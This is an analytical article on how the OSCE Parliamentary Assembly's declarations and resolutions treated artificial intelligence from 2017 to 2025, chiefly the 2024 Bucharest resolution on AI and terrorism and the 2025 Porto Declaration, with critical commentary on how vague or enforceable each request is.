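# The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's declarations and resolutions on artificial intelligence

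## The Assembly, its texts and its first statements on AI, to 2023

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly consists of about 320 members of national parliaments from North America, Europe and Central Asia. Every summer it adopts a political declaration and a set of resolutions, none of which binds a government. Artificial intelligence has appeared in these texts since at least 2019, at first in single sentences. It became a subject in its own right with a 2024 resolution on AI and terrorism.

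The Assembly's parent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), has 57 participating States, including the United States, Canada, Russia, every European Union member and the five Central Asian republics. It grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political commitments between the Cold War blocs on borders, economic co-operation and human rights. The OSCE still divides its work roughly along those lines, and the Assembly has a general committee for each area: political affairs and security; economic affairs, science, technology and environment; and democracy and human rights.

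Governments run the OSCE and decide by consensus, so a single State can block a decision. In the summer of 2023 they had still not agreed on who would chair the organisation the following year. The Assembly has complained about the consensus rule for years and adopts its own declarations by majority vote. Under the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), a text passes when more than half of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, are in favour. Each member has one vote, normally by show of hands. A majority of members must be present, which is 162 of the 323 seats. If all 162 voted, 82 votes would be enough to pass a text, about a quarter of the full membership. The United States has the largest delegation, with 17 seats, but it has no veto.

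The Standing Committee, where the heads of the national delegations sit, still takes most of its decisions by something close to consensus. Its rule is "consensus minus one", meaning that it takes at least two delegations to block a decision.

### How a text comes about

At the end of each annual session, every general committee elects a member as rapporteur for the coming year. The rapporteur writes a report on the committee's field and a draft resolution, which later becomes a chapter of the declaration. Both are due six weeks before the next session. The secretariat in Copenhagen then translates them into the Assembly's six official languages and sends them to the delegations.

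A draft begins with preambular paragraphs, which give reasons and open with words such as "Recalling" or "Alarmed by". The operative paragraphs that follow contain requests for action or statements of position. Several of the early mentions of AI are in preambles, so they are not requests for action.

Other members can change the draft in committee. An amendment needs the signatures of five members from two countries, must arrive two weeks before the session's first plenary and may concern only one paragraph. The committee votes on the amendments before it votes on the text. Unless the chair decides otherwise, only one supporter, one opponent and the rapporteur or chair speak on each amendment, for at most five minutes each, so a new sentence on AI can enter a declaration after 15 minutes of debate or less.

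Members can raise a subject outside the rapporteurs' drafts through a supplementary item, a separate draft resolution with its own principal sponsor. It needs at least twenty signatures from four countries, and no member may co-sponsor more than four such items. The sponsor must file it at least 35 days before the first plenary. The Standing Committee then decides by a two-thirds majority whether to put it on the agenda, which normally has room for fifteen such items, and sends it either to a general committee or straight to the plenary. Members can submit amendments until a week before the opening. An item debated at one session cannot return the next summer unless the President finds it urgent and topical, which can make it harder to build up a position on a fast-moving subject.

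A drafting committee removes repetitions and contradictions from the declaration before the plenary's final vote. The text then goes to the national parliaments and to the OSCE's Ministerial Council, where the foreign ministers meet. The ministers receive it "for their consideration", but the rules do not oblige them to answer it. Members can follow up with written questions to the Chairperson-in-Office, the minister who leads the OSCE for the year. Each delegation may submit one question a year, to be answered within six weeks.

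### What force the texts have, and whom they reach

The declarations have no legal force. In the preamble, members simply "offer the following views to the OSCE Ministers". The OSCE (2017) claimed on its own page about that year's session that the declaration "helps shape OSCE and national policy", but gave no example. The declarations more plausibly have influence through the members themselves, who sit in legislatures that pass binding laws. In debates there, it is useful to be able to quote a paragraph supported by colleagues from dozens of countries.

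The Assembly also builds on its own wording. It repeated a sentence about digitalization from 2017 in 2018 and 2019, each time referring to the year before. A phrase in one declaration has a fair chance of being repeated in a later one, even if no government has acted on it.

Attendance limits the reach of the Assembly's declarations. More than 260 parliamentarians from 55 OSCE countries attended the 2017 session in Minsk (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2017). More than 225 from 50 countries attended the 2023 session in Vancouver, according to the Assembly's *OSCE PA Vancouver Declaration adopted with strong calls for ending the war* (2023).

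Russia's absence matters most. The rules of July 2023 still gave it fifteen seats, second only to the United States. But the Assembly wanted Russia isolated after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in Vancouver it declared that Russian parliamentarians' unanimous support for the war effectively disqualified their parliament "as a responsible partner for dialogue". In early July 2024, as the Assembly's session in Bucharest ended, both chambers of the Russian parliament voted to suspend their participation. This weakens the Assembly's texts on AI, such as a request to governments about autonomous weapons, because lawmakers from one of the region's main military powers, in the middle of a war, have taken no part in writing them. China is also absent because it is not a participating State.

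### From digitalization to autonomous weapons, 2017–2019

The economic chapter of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Minsk Declaration and Resolutions* (2017) closes with a paragraph on "rapid advances in digitalization", whose consequences for security and democratic society, the members thought, "cannot yet be fully understood". They asked only for discussion at national and international level. Neither the economic chapter nor the security chapter mentions AI, though the security chapter deals with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The rapporteurs that year were Margareta Cederfelt, Marietta Tidei and Kyriakos Kyriakou-Hadjiyianni. In a separate resolution on new voting technologies, the members wanted source code open to scrutiny so that election observers could do their job.

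The following year, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Berlin Declaration and Resolutions* (2018) added that parliamentarians had a part to play in modernising national and international law as technology changed. It also included a resolution on the digital economy, which called for common standards on personal data and for labour-market rules that took account of digital change. The security and economic chapters again do not mention AI by name.

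It appears in both a year later, in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Luxembourg Declaration and Resolutions* (2019). Two operative paragraphs in the security chapter bear on the subject. In paragraph 29, the Assembly urged participating States to support international negotiations "to ban lethal autonomous weapons" through legally binding rules. The paragraph does not define the term, which usually means a weapon that can select and attack people without a human decision on each target. It directly follows a call to sign the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, so the members were treating these weapons as a matter of disarmament rather than of technology policy.

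For a first statement, this is a strong demand, because the members asked for a ban in international law rather than study or voluntary principles. They left open the questions negotiators would have to settle, such as how much human control is enough and whether the ban would cover defensive systems. Still, a government could tell whether it was complying by whether it supported negotiations on a ban.

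Paragraph 32 is much harder to apply. In it, the Assembly asked parliaments not to use AI "in situations where its use may carry risks". Taken literally, that rules out almost any use, since almost any tool may carry some risk. The Assembly set no threshold and gave no examples. It is also odd that the request was addressed only to parliaments, since police forces, armies and companies were far more likely to be using AI in risky ways in 2019. The drafters may have meant that parliaments should not permit such uses, but the wording covers only parliaments' own use of AI.

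The economic chapter of the same declaration is more favourable to AI. In preambular paragraph 43, the members recognised the "important role" of AI and other new technologies in solving environmental problems and reaching the United Nations' development goals. They also asked national parliaments for laws that would keep human beings at the centre of digitalization, and they wanted more girls and young women to study science and engineering, partly to reduce bias in new technologies. One committee was counting on AI's "robust deployment" while another wanted parliaments to keep away from it wherever it might be risky, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two chapters. Such mismatches are easy to produce because each chapter has its own rapporteur and committee vote, and the drafting committee's task is to tidy the result.

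### Vancouver, 2023

The Assembly met in Vancouver from 30 June to 4 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. The war in Ukraine dominated the session, but two of the three committees also had AI on their agendas. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Ukraine, artificial intelligence and energy security in focus* (2023) lists the rapporteurs as Laurynas Kasciunas of Lithuania for security, Gudrun Kugler of Austria for economy and technology, and Johan Büser of Sweden for human rights.

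Kugler's report and draft covered AI as one of about a dozen topics. Her committee produced paragraph 114 of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Vancouver Declaration and Resolutions* (2023), in which the Assembly encouraged "multidisciplinary efforts" to evaluate the effects of ChatGPT and similar technologies on democracy, education and privacy, to examine possible cybersecurity risks, and to develop "the appropriate regulatory frameworks". The Assembly's press office highlighted this sentence on AI when the declaration passed. The paragraph is topical and raises the need for regulation, but it doesn't say who should act, whereas neighbouring paragraphs call on governments or national parliaments by name. As a result, no particular body could be held responsible if the efforts were not made.

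Büser discussed AI in more depth, and according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, his report dwelt heavily on its potential to cause serious problems for democracy and human rights. He asked whether legal processes were in place to deal with such attacks on democracy, and whether populations were "sufficiently well-equipped to defend themselves". In the chapter the Assembly adopted, paragraphs 179 to 187 cover technology and people's rights, but the term "artificial intelligence" appears in only one of these nine paragraphs. The rest concern freedom of expression online, social media, disinformation and computer code.

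The emphasis on code is unique to this text. In paragraph 181 the members noted that information technologies and "computer coding" were influencing how people think, including about political polarization and violence, often with little or no democratic oversight by parliaments. They presumably had in mind the software that selects what social media users see. In paragraph 182 they said parliaments should look for ways to build respect for human rights into the coding process, with experts from civil society closely involved and parliamentary bodies overseeing the work. They did not explain how a parliamentary committee would oversee the writing of software at a private company, quite possibly in another country.

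In paragraph 183 of the Vancouver Declaration, the Assembly asked each national parliament to give all its members "training related to information technology coding and artificial intelligence" so that they could exercise democratic oversight of "modern communication systems". A later Assembly resolution accurately credits Vancouver with this call for training, but the reference might suggest a broader purpose. The stated purpose does not extend to military AI, policing or the labour market. Even so, this is the most practical of the AI requests up to 2023. It specifies who should provide what, a parliament could meet it without waiting for any government, and anyone could check whether it had.

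The same chapter is cautious about regulating content. The members saw a need for more attention to social media, "and potentially regulation", so that accurate information could circulate. In the next paragraph, they voiced concern about attempts to justify censorship by pointing to disinformation. They also recommended reviewing school curricula so that future generations could recognise false information and defend themselves against it.

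Two of the resolutions that the Assembly adopted alongside the declaration mention AI in their preambles. In the one on future generations, the members were "alarmed by the unpredictable risks and threats" that came from inadequate stewardship of emerging technologies and AI, and from the militarization of science. The preceding paragraph describes nuclear war as an existential threat to humanity. In the operative part, the members urged participating States to give priority to assessing threats and preparing a response to "existential risks and global shocks". They did not list AI among the existential risks, so that connection is an inference from the separate paragraphs, but they did place AI among the dangers to people not yet born. Their practical requests were for institutions such as ombudspersons for future generations and parliamentary committees on the future, like those that Finland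 and Iceland already had.

The other resolution, on science diplomacy, lists AI with hydrogen and medical technology as a promising field for international co-operation.

Kasciunas's security chapter does not mention AI. Its 51 paragraphs are mostly about Russia's war, with some on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and they do not repeat the 2019 call for a ban on autonomous weapons. None of the sixteen supplementary items in Vancouver had AI as its main subject. The first item that did came a year later, in Bucharest.

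## 2024: the Bucharest resolution on AI and terrorism

On 2 July 2024, at its annual session in Bucharest, the Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution devoted to AI, the *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2024). Its ten operative paragraphs have two aims that sometimes conflict, to keep terrorists from misusing AI and to help the authorities use it against them.

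The draft came from the Ad Hoc Committee on Countering Terrorism, which the Assembly set up in July 2017. The Assembly's President appoints the committee's ten to sixteen members. Bonabello and Hennings (2026), who both worked in the Assembly's secretariat, describe the committee in *Parliamentary Diplomacy and Cooperation on Counterterrorism*. Thirty-eight parliamentarians from 27 States served on it between 2017 and the end of 2024, about 60 per cent of them from broadly conservative groups. A senior adviser and a research assistant supported them. Bonabello and Hennings concede that the Assembly had little expertise in a field usually left to specialists, and that the committee kept losing members to elections.

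### From Vienna to Bucharest

Public preparation for the resolution took about four months. It began at the Assembly's Winter Meeting in Vienna on 22 and 23 February 2024, where the economic committee held a special debate on AI as "a technological breakthrough with security implications". Three invited experts spoke (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2024). Nikolas Ott of Microsoft presented the company's five-point plan for governing AI. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned of "cognitive warfare", which uses subversion to undermine democracies. Isabell Claus, co-founder of Thinkers.ai, said that existing regulations limit data analysis and so make it harder to detect emergencies early. Many of the members who spoke wanted AI regulated, though others used the debate to talk about climate change or corruption.

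The counter-terrorism committee held a meeting in Vienna titled "Artificial Intelligence and Counter-Terrorism: A Double-edged Sword?". Kamil Aydin of Türkiye, then the committee's vice-chair, told the full Assembly that deepfakes and generative AI were pressing challenges, but that AI could also help against terrorist groups.

The governments' side of the OSCE was also working on AI and terrorism. On 14 March, its counter-terrorism unit and its media freedom office held an expert meeting with the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague. According to the OSCE's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Preventing and Countering Violent Extremism* (2026), the aim was to give States policy guidance grounded in human rights. The members did not mention this meeting in their resolution, though they listed many of their own.

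On 20 May the Portuguese parliament hosted a one-day conference in Lisbon. About 170 people took part, 70 of them parliamentarians from 27 participating States. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the discussions, which ranged from copyright to nuclear weapons. On terrorism, participants worried about swarms of armed drones that could carry out co-ordinated attacks, and about the use of immersive technologies for training and recruitment. Experts at the conference thought a global agreement on AI would be ideal but was unrealistic for now, and wanted blocs such as the EU to go first. The most frequent proposals included clear labels on AI-generated content, more openness about training data, and a way to appeal to a human when a machine makes a decision.

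The resolution includes labels and training data but not the appeal to a human. The conference can't have shaped the text much, though, because the draft already had a title when the conference met and the sponsor had to file it by 25 May, only five days later. In the adopted text, the members mistakenly call the event a conference on "Security in the Age of Artificial Conference".

Emanuele Loperfido, an Italian member of the counter-terrorism committee, sponsored the draft on its behalf. It was a key item at the committee's meeting in Bucharest on 30 June (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2024). Loperfido told colleagues that the text aimed to use AI's strengths for collective security as well as reduce its risks. The plenary passed it without amendments two days later. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2024) published only a short summary of the debate, with no vote count. Speakers widely agreed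 that AI could detect suspicious behaviour and prevent attacks. They also worried about misuse by terrorist groups and supported regulation. The summary includes no privacy objections.

The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement on AI than it looks, because the plenary has unanimously adopted all five resolutions the committee has drafted since 2017, according to Bonabello and Hennings. When members disagreed over whether to bring home the children of foreign fighters from camps in Syria and Iraq, the Assembly took no formal position.

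### What the Assembly asked for

In paragraph 18, the Assembly urged participating States to strengthen their laws on developing, deploying and using AI, to prevent misuse by terrorists while protecting human rights and personal data. It wanted those laws to be in line with United Nations and EU standards, "such as the recently adopted EU AI Act", which sorts AI systems by level of risk and sets bans or obligations accordingly. The Assembly cited the Act again in paragraph 20 as a model for "independent regulatory bodies" that would monitor AI by level of risk and look particularly for threats of radicalization and terrorism.

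In the 27 OSCE States that belong to the EU, much of this was already coming into force. The request mattered more for the other 30, which had no part in writing the Act and include the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The Act is also an awkward model for counter-terrorism, because it exempts systems that States use exclusively for national security or defence. A State could copy all of it and still leave its intelligence services' use of AI largely unregulated. The Act restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions that include the threat of a terrorist attack.

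The members did not mention the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI in the resolution. The Council had adopted the convention, the first international treaty on AI, three days before the Lisbon conference, where participants praised it. It is open to countries outside Europe, which makes it a more natural model for an organisation that stretches from Canada to Kyrgyzstan.

In paragraph 19, the Assembly encouraged States to criminalize the development, distribution or use of AI "for terrorist purposes", including propaganda, recruitment, financing and co-ordination. Most of these acts are already crimes whatever tool the offender uses, so the main addition is the liability of developers and distributors. The wording clearly covers someone who builds a recruitment bot for a terrorist group, but presumably not a company whose general-purpose model a terrorist later misuses, since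 the company had no terrorist purpose. The members did not say what they expected of such a company. At a panel in Riyadh in December 2024, where Aydin and Loperfido both spoke, the discussion favoured "technology-neutral" laws, according to the summary in dig.watch's *Parliamentary approaches to ICT and UN SC Resolution 1373* (2024). A separate offence for AI would be hard to reconcile with that approach.

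The resolution also does not define terrorism. The members recalled a 2004 Security Council resolution that comes close to defining it, but did not adopt its wording. In Riyadh, an audience member from Qatar's Shura Council asked about governments that use the term too broadly. The missing definition matters for any new offence, especially one that covers propaganda, because a government that calls its critics terrorists could prosecute them for a video made with AI.

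In paragraph 22, the Assembly urged States to require labels on "all AI-generated, or manipulated, content" and on all human interactions with AI systems. This is the resolution's most concrete demand and its least realistic. Taken literally, it would cover a retouched holiday photograph and every use of a search engine, and terrorist groups will not label their own deepfakes. The rule could still help if the companies behind popular generators built in the labels and platforms checked for them, but the Assembly did not ask for either. Its stated aim was only to help people tell genuine material from artificial and to improve their media literacy. In paragraph 23, it supported the same aim by calling for public education, especially for young people.

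Paragraph 24 calls for partnerships between governments and business, partly "to enforce greater transparency standards on private developers and investors" about training methods and training data. A partnership is an odd way to enforce standards, since a company can refuse to join or can leave. The link to terrorism is also weak, although disclosure might reveal that a developer had left bomb-making manuals in the training data. But publishing training methods in full could help people build a model without safeguards. That risk depends largely on whether developers disclose to regulators or to the public, which the Assembly did not specify.

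In its remaining requests, the Assembly asked States to share information about AI-enabled terrorism (paragraph 25) and governments and parliaments to exchange good practice (paragraph 26). It set no deadline in any of the ten paragraphs and did not ask any government to report back. It left the counter-terrorism committee to support implementation "as appropriate" (paragraph 27).

### The evidence on terrorist use of AI

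The preamble describes in general terms how terrorists might use AI to plan and carry out crimes, or to spread conspiracy theories through deepfakes and cloned voices. The members cited no cases or figures. They did welcome a study by two UN bodies, *Algorithms and Terrorism*, but it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

According to dig.watch's transcript of the Riyadh panel, Aydin, by then the committee's chair, cited the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body that technology companies founded, as reporting a 32 per cent increase in "AI-enabled extremist content" between 2020 and 2023. He added that 90 per cent of terrorist propaganda now spreads online. The first figure has no starting number, so it could mean a few dozen extra items or many thousands. It is also surprisingly low for a period in which image generators and chatbots became mass products, so it is unclear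 what counted as AI-enabled. The second figure is about the internet and would be much the same without AI.

Two cases fit dangers that the Assembly named, one involving propaganda and the other planning. In the spring of 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, including one about the attack on a concert hall near Moscow that March. In May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. US investigators later said that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. It is not clear that AI made a decisive difference in either case, since extremists produced polished videos before 2024 and information on explosives was available before chatbots.

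The drone swarms that worried participants in Lisbon would be a much bigger change. The resolution does not mention them, and five months after Bucharest Loperfido still described the misuse of drones as a possibility, saying that AI tools "could enable" individuals or groups to misuse them for surveillance or targeted attacks.

The Assembly had reason to be concerned, but it had not shown how large the problem was. AI models have become far more capable since then, and the few known cases from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what a determined group could do with current models. In the resolution, the Assembly asked regulators to identify and reduce threats, but it did not ask developers to test whether a model would help someone plan an attack. It also did not address what a company should do when it notices a user trying to plan one.

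### Surveillance and privacy

The Assembly also wanted governments to make more use of AI. In paragraph 21, it recommended research and development on AI tools for "detecting, monitoring, and countering terrorist activities", including tools for law enforcement. The members seem to have had in mind the kind of analysis described in preambular paragraph 12, which searches vast amounts of data, such as financial transactions and communications, for patterns that might point to terrorist planning or recruitment.

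Both paragraphs include safeguards. The members acknowledged the risk of algorithmic bias, mentioned the right to privacy, and asked for transparency, accountability and respect for human rights in the design and use of the tools. In preambular paragraph 13, they stressed that AI must be "fully subject to human control and the rule of law".

These are sound principles, but they leave the hard decisions to governments. Searching a whole population's communications for suspicious patterns means processing the messages of people who are not suspected of anything. The Assembly did not say whether that is acceptable, whether a judge should have to approve it, or how long an agency may keep the data. Participants in Lisbon had asked for strict data protection with "effective legal remedies", and some had raised concerns about Chinese surveillance systems that governments use to suppress democratic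 movements. The resolution includes no remedy for people the software wrongly flags and no limit on exports.

Wrong flags would be common because terrorism is so rare. Suppose an agency scans the messages of 100 million people, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack, with software that classifies 99 per cent of both the planners and the innocent correctly. It would flag 990 planners and about a million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Real systems improve these odds by combining several sources and starting from narrower groups, but even very accurate software still mostly flags the wrong people. Human control then means officers checking a great many false leads, and bias in the software affects who is wrongly flagged.

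The members cited a policy manual from the OSCE's media freedom office as an example of existing efforts to protect rights when States use AI for surveillance and intelligence gathering. The manual covers AI and freedom of expression, so it is at best a partial guide for a security service.

AI can still be useful against terrorism. Software that helps investigators search one suspect's seized phone raises far fewer problems than software that scans everyone's messages. The resolution would have been more useful if it had distinguished between the two.

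### AI in the rest of the Bucharest Declaration

The resolution is one of sixteen supplementary items in the Bucharest Declaration, which also contains chapters from the three general committees. Judging by the Assembly's account of the session, only the economic committee's chapter clearly addressed AI. Gudrun Kugler, again the committee's rapporteur, called for responsible development of AI, citing benefits for competitiveness and government but warning of disinformation, human rights abuses and biased decisions. Dozens of members spoke in the debate, several of them about AI, and the committee adopted the chapter with seven amendments.

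Tobias Winkler of Germany presented a security chapter on Ukraine, the Middle East, Moldova, the South Caucasus and the OSCE's institutional problems. Malik Ben Achour of Belgium devoted the human rights chapter to armed conflict, displaced people, fundamental freedoms and the defence of the OSCE. The account does not mention AI in connection with either chapter.

In 2026 the Assembly said that its Bucharest texts had covered autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and discriminatory profiling, but the terrorism resolution covers these subjects only in part. It does not mention autonomous weapons, although participants in Lisbon had wanted international co-operation on them. It mentions surveillance mainly as something that States already do and should do with respect for human rights. Its closest reference to discriminatory profiling is the phrase "algorithmic biases". Kugler's chapter, which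 warns about biased decisions, is a more likely basis for the Assembly's claim about profiling.

The Assembly's publicity at the time had a narrower focus. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Bucharest Declaration adopted with calls by parliamentarians for co-operation, dialogue and adherence* (2024) has one sentence on AI, about misuse by terrorist organisations and the need for national law.

Participants in Lisbon had also suggested a sub-committee to follow AI regularly. By September 2024 the Assembly had a Special Representative on AI, who attended an OSCE economic forum in Prague that month, according to the Assembly's *To ensure beneficial use of AI, forward-looking policies and regulations are needed*.

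### What followed

The counter-terrorism committee promoted the resolution mainly at international meetings. On 5 December 2024 the Italian parliament hosted a policy dialogue in Rome on terrorist use of AI and other new technologies, in co-operation with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Under OSCE PA leadership, legislators from across the globe* (2024) reports about 100 participants, and Aydin later said that thirteen parliamentary assemblies took part. Loperfido, now the committee's vice-chair, presented the Bucharest text as one of the first attempts at policy on both the dangers and uses of AI in this field. Tsogtbaatar Damdin of Mongolia warned against regulating AI too much or too little.

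The Riyadh panel took place thirteen days later, during the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Aydin joined by video because the Turkish parliament was debating the budget. This is a small example of what Bonabello and Hennings consider the committee's most significant practical constraint: members also have work in their national parliaments, and new business quickly distracts them from the results of international meetings.

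In paragraph 23, the Assembly asked governments to work on education, and it has since done some of this work itself. In its 2026 declaration, it welcomed the launch of "School Dialogues" on preventing youth radicalization, which bring students and teachers together with experts and parliamentarians. The dialogues are meant to foster critical thinking and digital literacy, so they address the audience for extremist propaganda rather than the technology behind it.

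It is much harder to establish whether the resolution has changed any country's law. Bonabello and Hennings say that the committee's effect on national parliaments is difficult to assess without more data. They say the Assembly's 2023 resolution against the Russian private military company Wagner served as a basis for similar positions in other assemblies and national parliaments. For the AI resolution, they give no such example and say only that they expect it to have a positive influence on regulation. As former insiders with a favourable view of the committee, they had good reason to mention any national law that cited the resolution.

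Even if a State passed a law that matched the resolution, it would be hard to credit the Assembly. EU members had to apply the AI Act anyway, and the Assembly had taken its main ideas on risk levels from that Act.

The committee can ask national parliaments what their governments have done. In 2019 the Assembly co-ordinated 56 of them in checking how far their governments had met binding UN Security Council obligations on border security and information sharing. Bonabello and Hennings suggest similar exercises on AI, and sending every delegation a questionnaire on follow-up to the committee's recommendations. The AI resolution has no binding obligations behind it, but a delegation could still report whether its country has an independent AI regulator or a labelling law.

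## 2025: the Porto Declaration and the Special Representative on AI

At its next annual session, in Porto from 29 June to 3 July 2025, the Assembly passed no resolution devoted to AI. Most of its statements on the subject are in the main text of its *Porto Declaration and Resolutions* (2025). Thirteen of the 219 paragraphs in the three committees' chapters mention AI. Ten are in the chapter on the economy, technology and the environment, and three are in the chapter on human rights.

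The security chapter, which Tobias Winkler of Germany drafted, does not address AI. It is mostly about Russia's war against Ukraine, with passages on the Middle East, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. AI was relevant to the chapter because by 2025 both sides in Ukraine were fitting some drones with software that keeps steering towards a target after jamming cuts the radio link. The security committee agreed to 26 amendments to Winkler's draft, but the final text still did not cover the subject.

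### The economic and technology chapter

The rapporteur for this chapter was Paula Cardoso, the head of the Portuguese delegation. In *Report for the General Committee on Economic Affairs, Science, Technology and Environment*, Cardoso (2025) called AI "probably the main transformative technological development of recent decades". She cited a survey by the EU's vocational training agency in which many workers feared that AI would eliminate their jobs, and she wanted training to change accordingly. She also expected fossil fuels to supply much of the power for AI's data centres, especially in the United States and China, which could endanger climate commitments. She warned that States could use AI as a "diplomatic weapon", for instance by buying up start-ups in other regions, and told colleagues to watch the chip industry.

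The Assembly turned her points about jobs and energy into requests to governments. It encouraged participating States to prioritise innovation and worker retraining (paragraph 142), and to assess and reduce the environmental impact of AI through "energy-efficient algorithms" and co-operation on green technology standards (paragraph 137). The members, who in 2019 had looked to AI to help solve environmental problems, now also saw it as a cause of them.

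The remedy does not quite address Cardoso's concern about where the electricity comes from. A more efficient algorithm uses less energy per task, but it also makes AI cheaper, so people may use it more and total consumption may still rise. The Assembly did not ask companies to publish their data centres' power use, or governments to make sure that new centres run on clean energy. Elsewhere in the chapter, it did call for less dependence on fossil fuels in general.

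Her geopolitical point mostly disappeared. The closest paragraph is about securing rare earths and other materials for digital products, and it does not mention AI.

The chapter also covers several problems that Cardoso's report does not raise. The members welcomed AI's potential in energy, health care, education and public administration (paragraph 113), but were concerned that the "opacity" of AI decisions could lead to bias (paragraph 114). This slightly misstates the cause, because bias usually comes from a system's training data or design, and opacity makes it harder to notice. A company could therefore explain its system fully and still leave the bias in place.

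Paragraph 136 contains the main request, for "regulatory frameworks" that make AI ethical, transparent and secure, protect rights and personal data, and still leave room for innovation. A year earlier, the Assembly had pointed to the EU AI Act as a model. In Porto it named no model, neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The omission probably made the paragraph easier for countries outside the EU to accept, but it also made it vaguer, and almost any government with an AI strategy could say it was already complying.

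In the same paragraph, the members blamed "algorithmic biases" for both discrimination and polarization, which are different problems with different remedies. A hiring tool that marks down women is biased in the ordinary sense, and an audit can find that bias. A social media feed may polarize people by showing them angry posts that hold their attention, even if it treats no group unfairly.

In paragraph 135, the Assembly asked little more of governments and parliaments than to keep up with new technology and provide "adequate oversight mechanisms". It was more specific in paragraph 141, where it called on institutions and governments to get better at detecting and countering foreign manipulation of information, including by "AI-driven bots, algorithmic manipulation and deepfakes". It did not repeat its 2023 request that parliaments train their own members in AI, although it stressed AI literacy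 for young people in paragraph 112. In paragraph 140, it proposed an ad hoc committee on AI.

The economic committee adopted 12 amendments to the chapter containing most of the AI text and then passed it by 42 votes to 2, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly. More than 200 parliamentarians had come to Porto, so only a fraction of them voted on the chapter before it reached the plenary.

### Elections, the media and human rights

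Carina Ödebrink of Sweden drafted the human rights chapter, which her committee passed by 56 votes to 1. In the chapter's preamble, the members recognized the risks that AI poses to media freedom and elections through the spread of false information (paragraph 182). In response, they asked for stronger safeguards against disinformation and foreign interference (paragraph 215). This request overlaps heavily with paragraph 141 in Cardoso's chapter, and the drafting committee left both in.

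Paragraph 216 is stronger. The Assembly urged States and "relevant stakeholders" not to use any AI system that fails to "guarantee compliance" with human rights law. It also asked them to avoid systems that create "undue risks" for people's rights, especially those of vulnerable groups. The wording closely resembles a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, but the UN resolution was directed at systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law, a much smaller class. Hardly any system can guarantee compliance, since even a translation tool could garble an asylum seeker's testimony.

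Under a literal reading, the Assembly asked States to give up most uses of AI in government, which is hard to reconcile with its enthusiasm for AI in public administration in paragraph 113. The members more likely meant to repeat the UN standard and made it stricter by accident. Even so, "undue risks" is an improvement on 2019, when the Assembly asked parliaments to avoid AI wherever it might carry any risk, because the new wording allows governments to weigh risks against benefits. However, the members gave no example of an undue risk.

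### AI in the session's other resolutions

None of the session's 21 supplementary items had AI as its subject, according to the report by the Canadian Delegation to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, which names every item and its sponsor. During the session, the Assembly listed "artificial intelligence and misuse of technology" among the subjects that members would debate, but if a member had prepared a separate draft on AI, it did not reach the agenda.

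Its wording could still have entered Cardoso's chapter through amendments. The order of the paragraphs fits that explanation, since the requests on regulation and energy appear together, but the chapter returns to AI, with the proposed committee, only after a paragraph on gender balance in the Assembly. This is weak evidence, because a rapporteur's original draft can also be poorly ordered.

Five of the 21 resolutions mention AI. The most precise demand is in a resolution on corruption, organized crime and terrorism, sponsored by Irene Charalambides of Cyprus. In paragraph 35, the Assembly supported "mandatory transparency standards for AI systems", with audit trails, public disclosure for high-risk uses, and independent review and redress when corruption or misuse occurs. An audit trail records what a system did and on what data, so that an investigator can later reconstruct a decision.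 The mention of redress is an advance on the 2024 resolution on terrorism, which offered nothing to people whom software wrongly flags. But because it is limited to corruption and misuse, it does not cover people wrongly flagged by a properly run system.

Kamil Aydin, the chair of the counter-terrorism committee, sponsored the resolution on youth radicalization. In the preamble, members expressed concern that social media companies design their ranking algorithms to hold users' attention for commercial reasons, exposing young people to more and more harmful content. This is a clear account of how the problem might arise, but the resolution's requests do not follow from it. The Assembly invited States to "carefully monitor and regulate AI-driven tools" to stop people misusing them to amplify extremism, violent misogyny or misinformation (paragraph 28), and asked everyone involved to promote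 the ethical use of technology (paragraph 29). It did not ask platforms to change how they rank posts for minors, or to let researchers study the effects. Including misinformation is also risky, because the word covers false statements made in good faith, and a government could use such a rule against its critics.

Two resolutions favour wider use of AI. In one on falling birth rates, sponsored by Gudrun Kugler, the Assembly encouraged AI and automation as a way "to mitigate labour shortages". The same committee had just approved Cardoso's chapter, which includes a concern about AI's effect on labour markets. The two positions are compatible, because a country may be short of nurses while its translators lose work, but the members did not say which jobs they meant.

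The other resolution, on multilingualism, came from Pascal Allizard of France. The Assembly often publishes working documents only in English. In the resolution, members invited the Assembly's secretariat to use AI to translate more of these documents into the other official languages at lower cost. Marilène Gill of Canada added an amendment that warned of the risks of AI translation and called for a professional to review official texts before the secretariat distributes them. This is one of the few AI requests the Assembly can carry out itself. The Assembly also had a financial reason to do so, since it had just frozen its budget at about €4.4 million.

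The fifth resolution, on future generations, asks States to promote "the ethical use of artificial intelligence" as part of preparing young people for technological change. A resolution on the same theme two years earlier expressed alarm at AI's unpredictable risks to people not yet born.

### The Special Representative

The Assembly's President can appoint members to follow a subject between sessions. In August 2024, a month after the Bucharest session, President Pia Kauma of Finland appointed Tine Novak as the first Special Representative on AI. Novak had sat in Slovenia's parliament since 2022 and headed its delegation to the Assembly.

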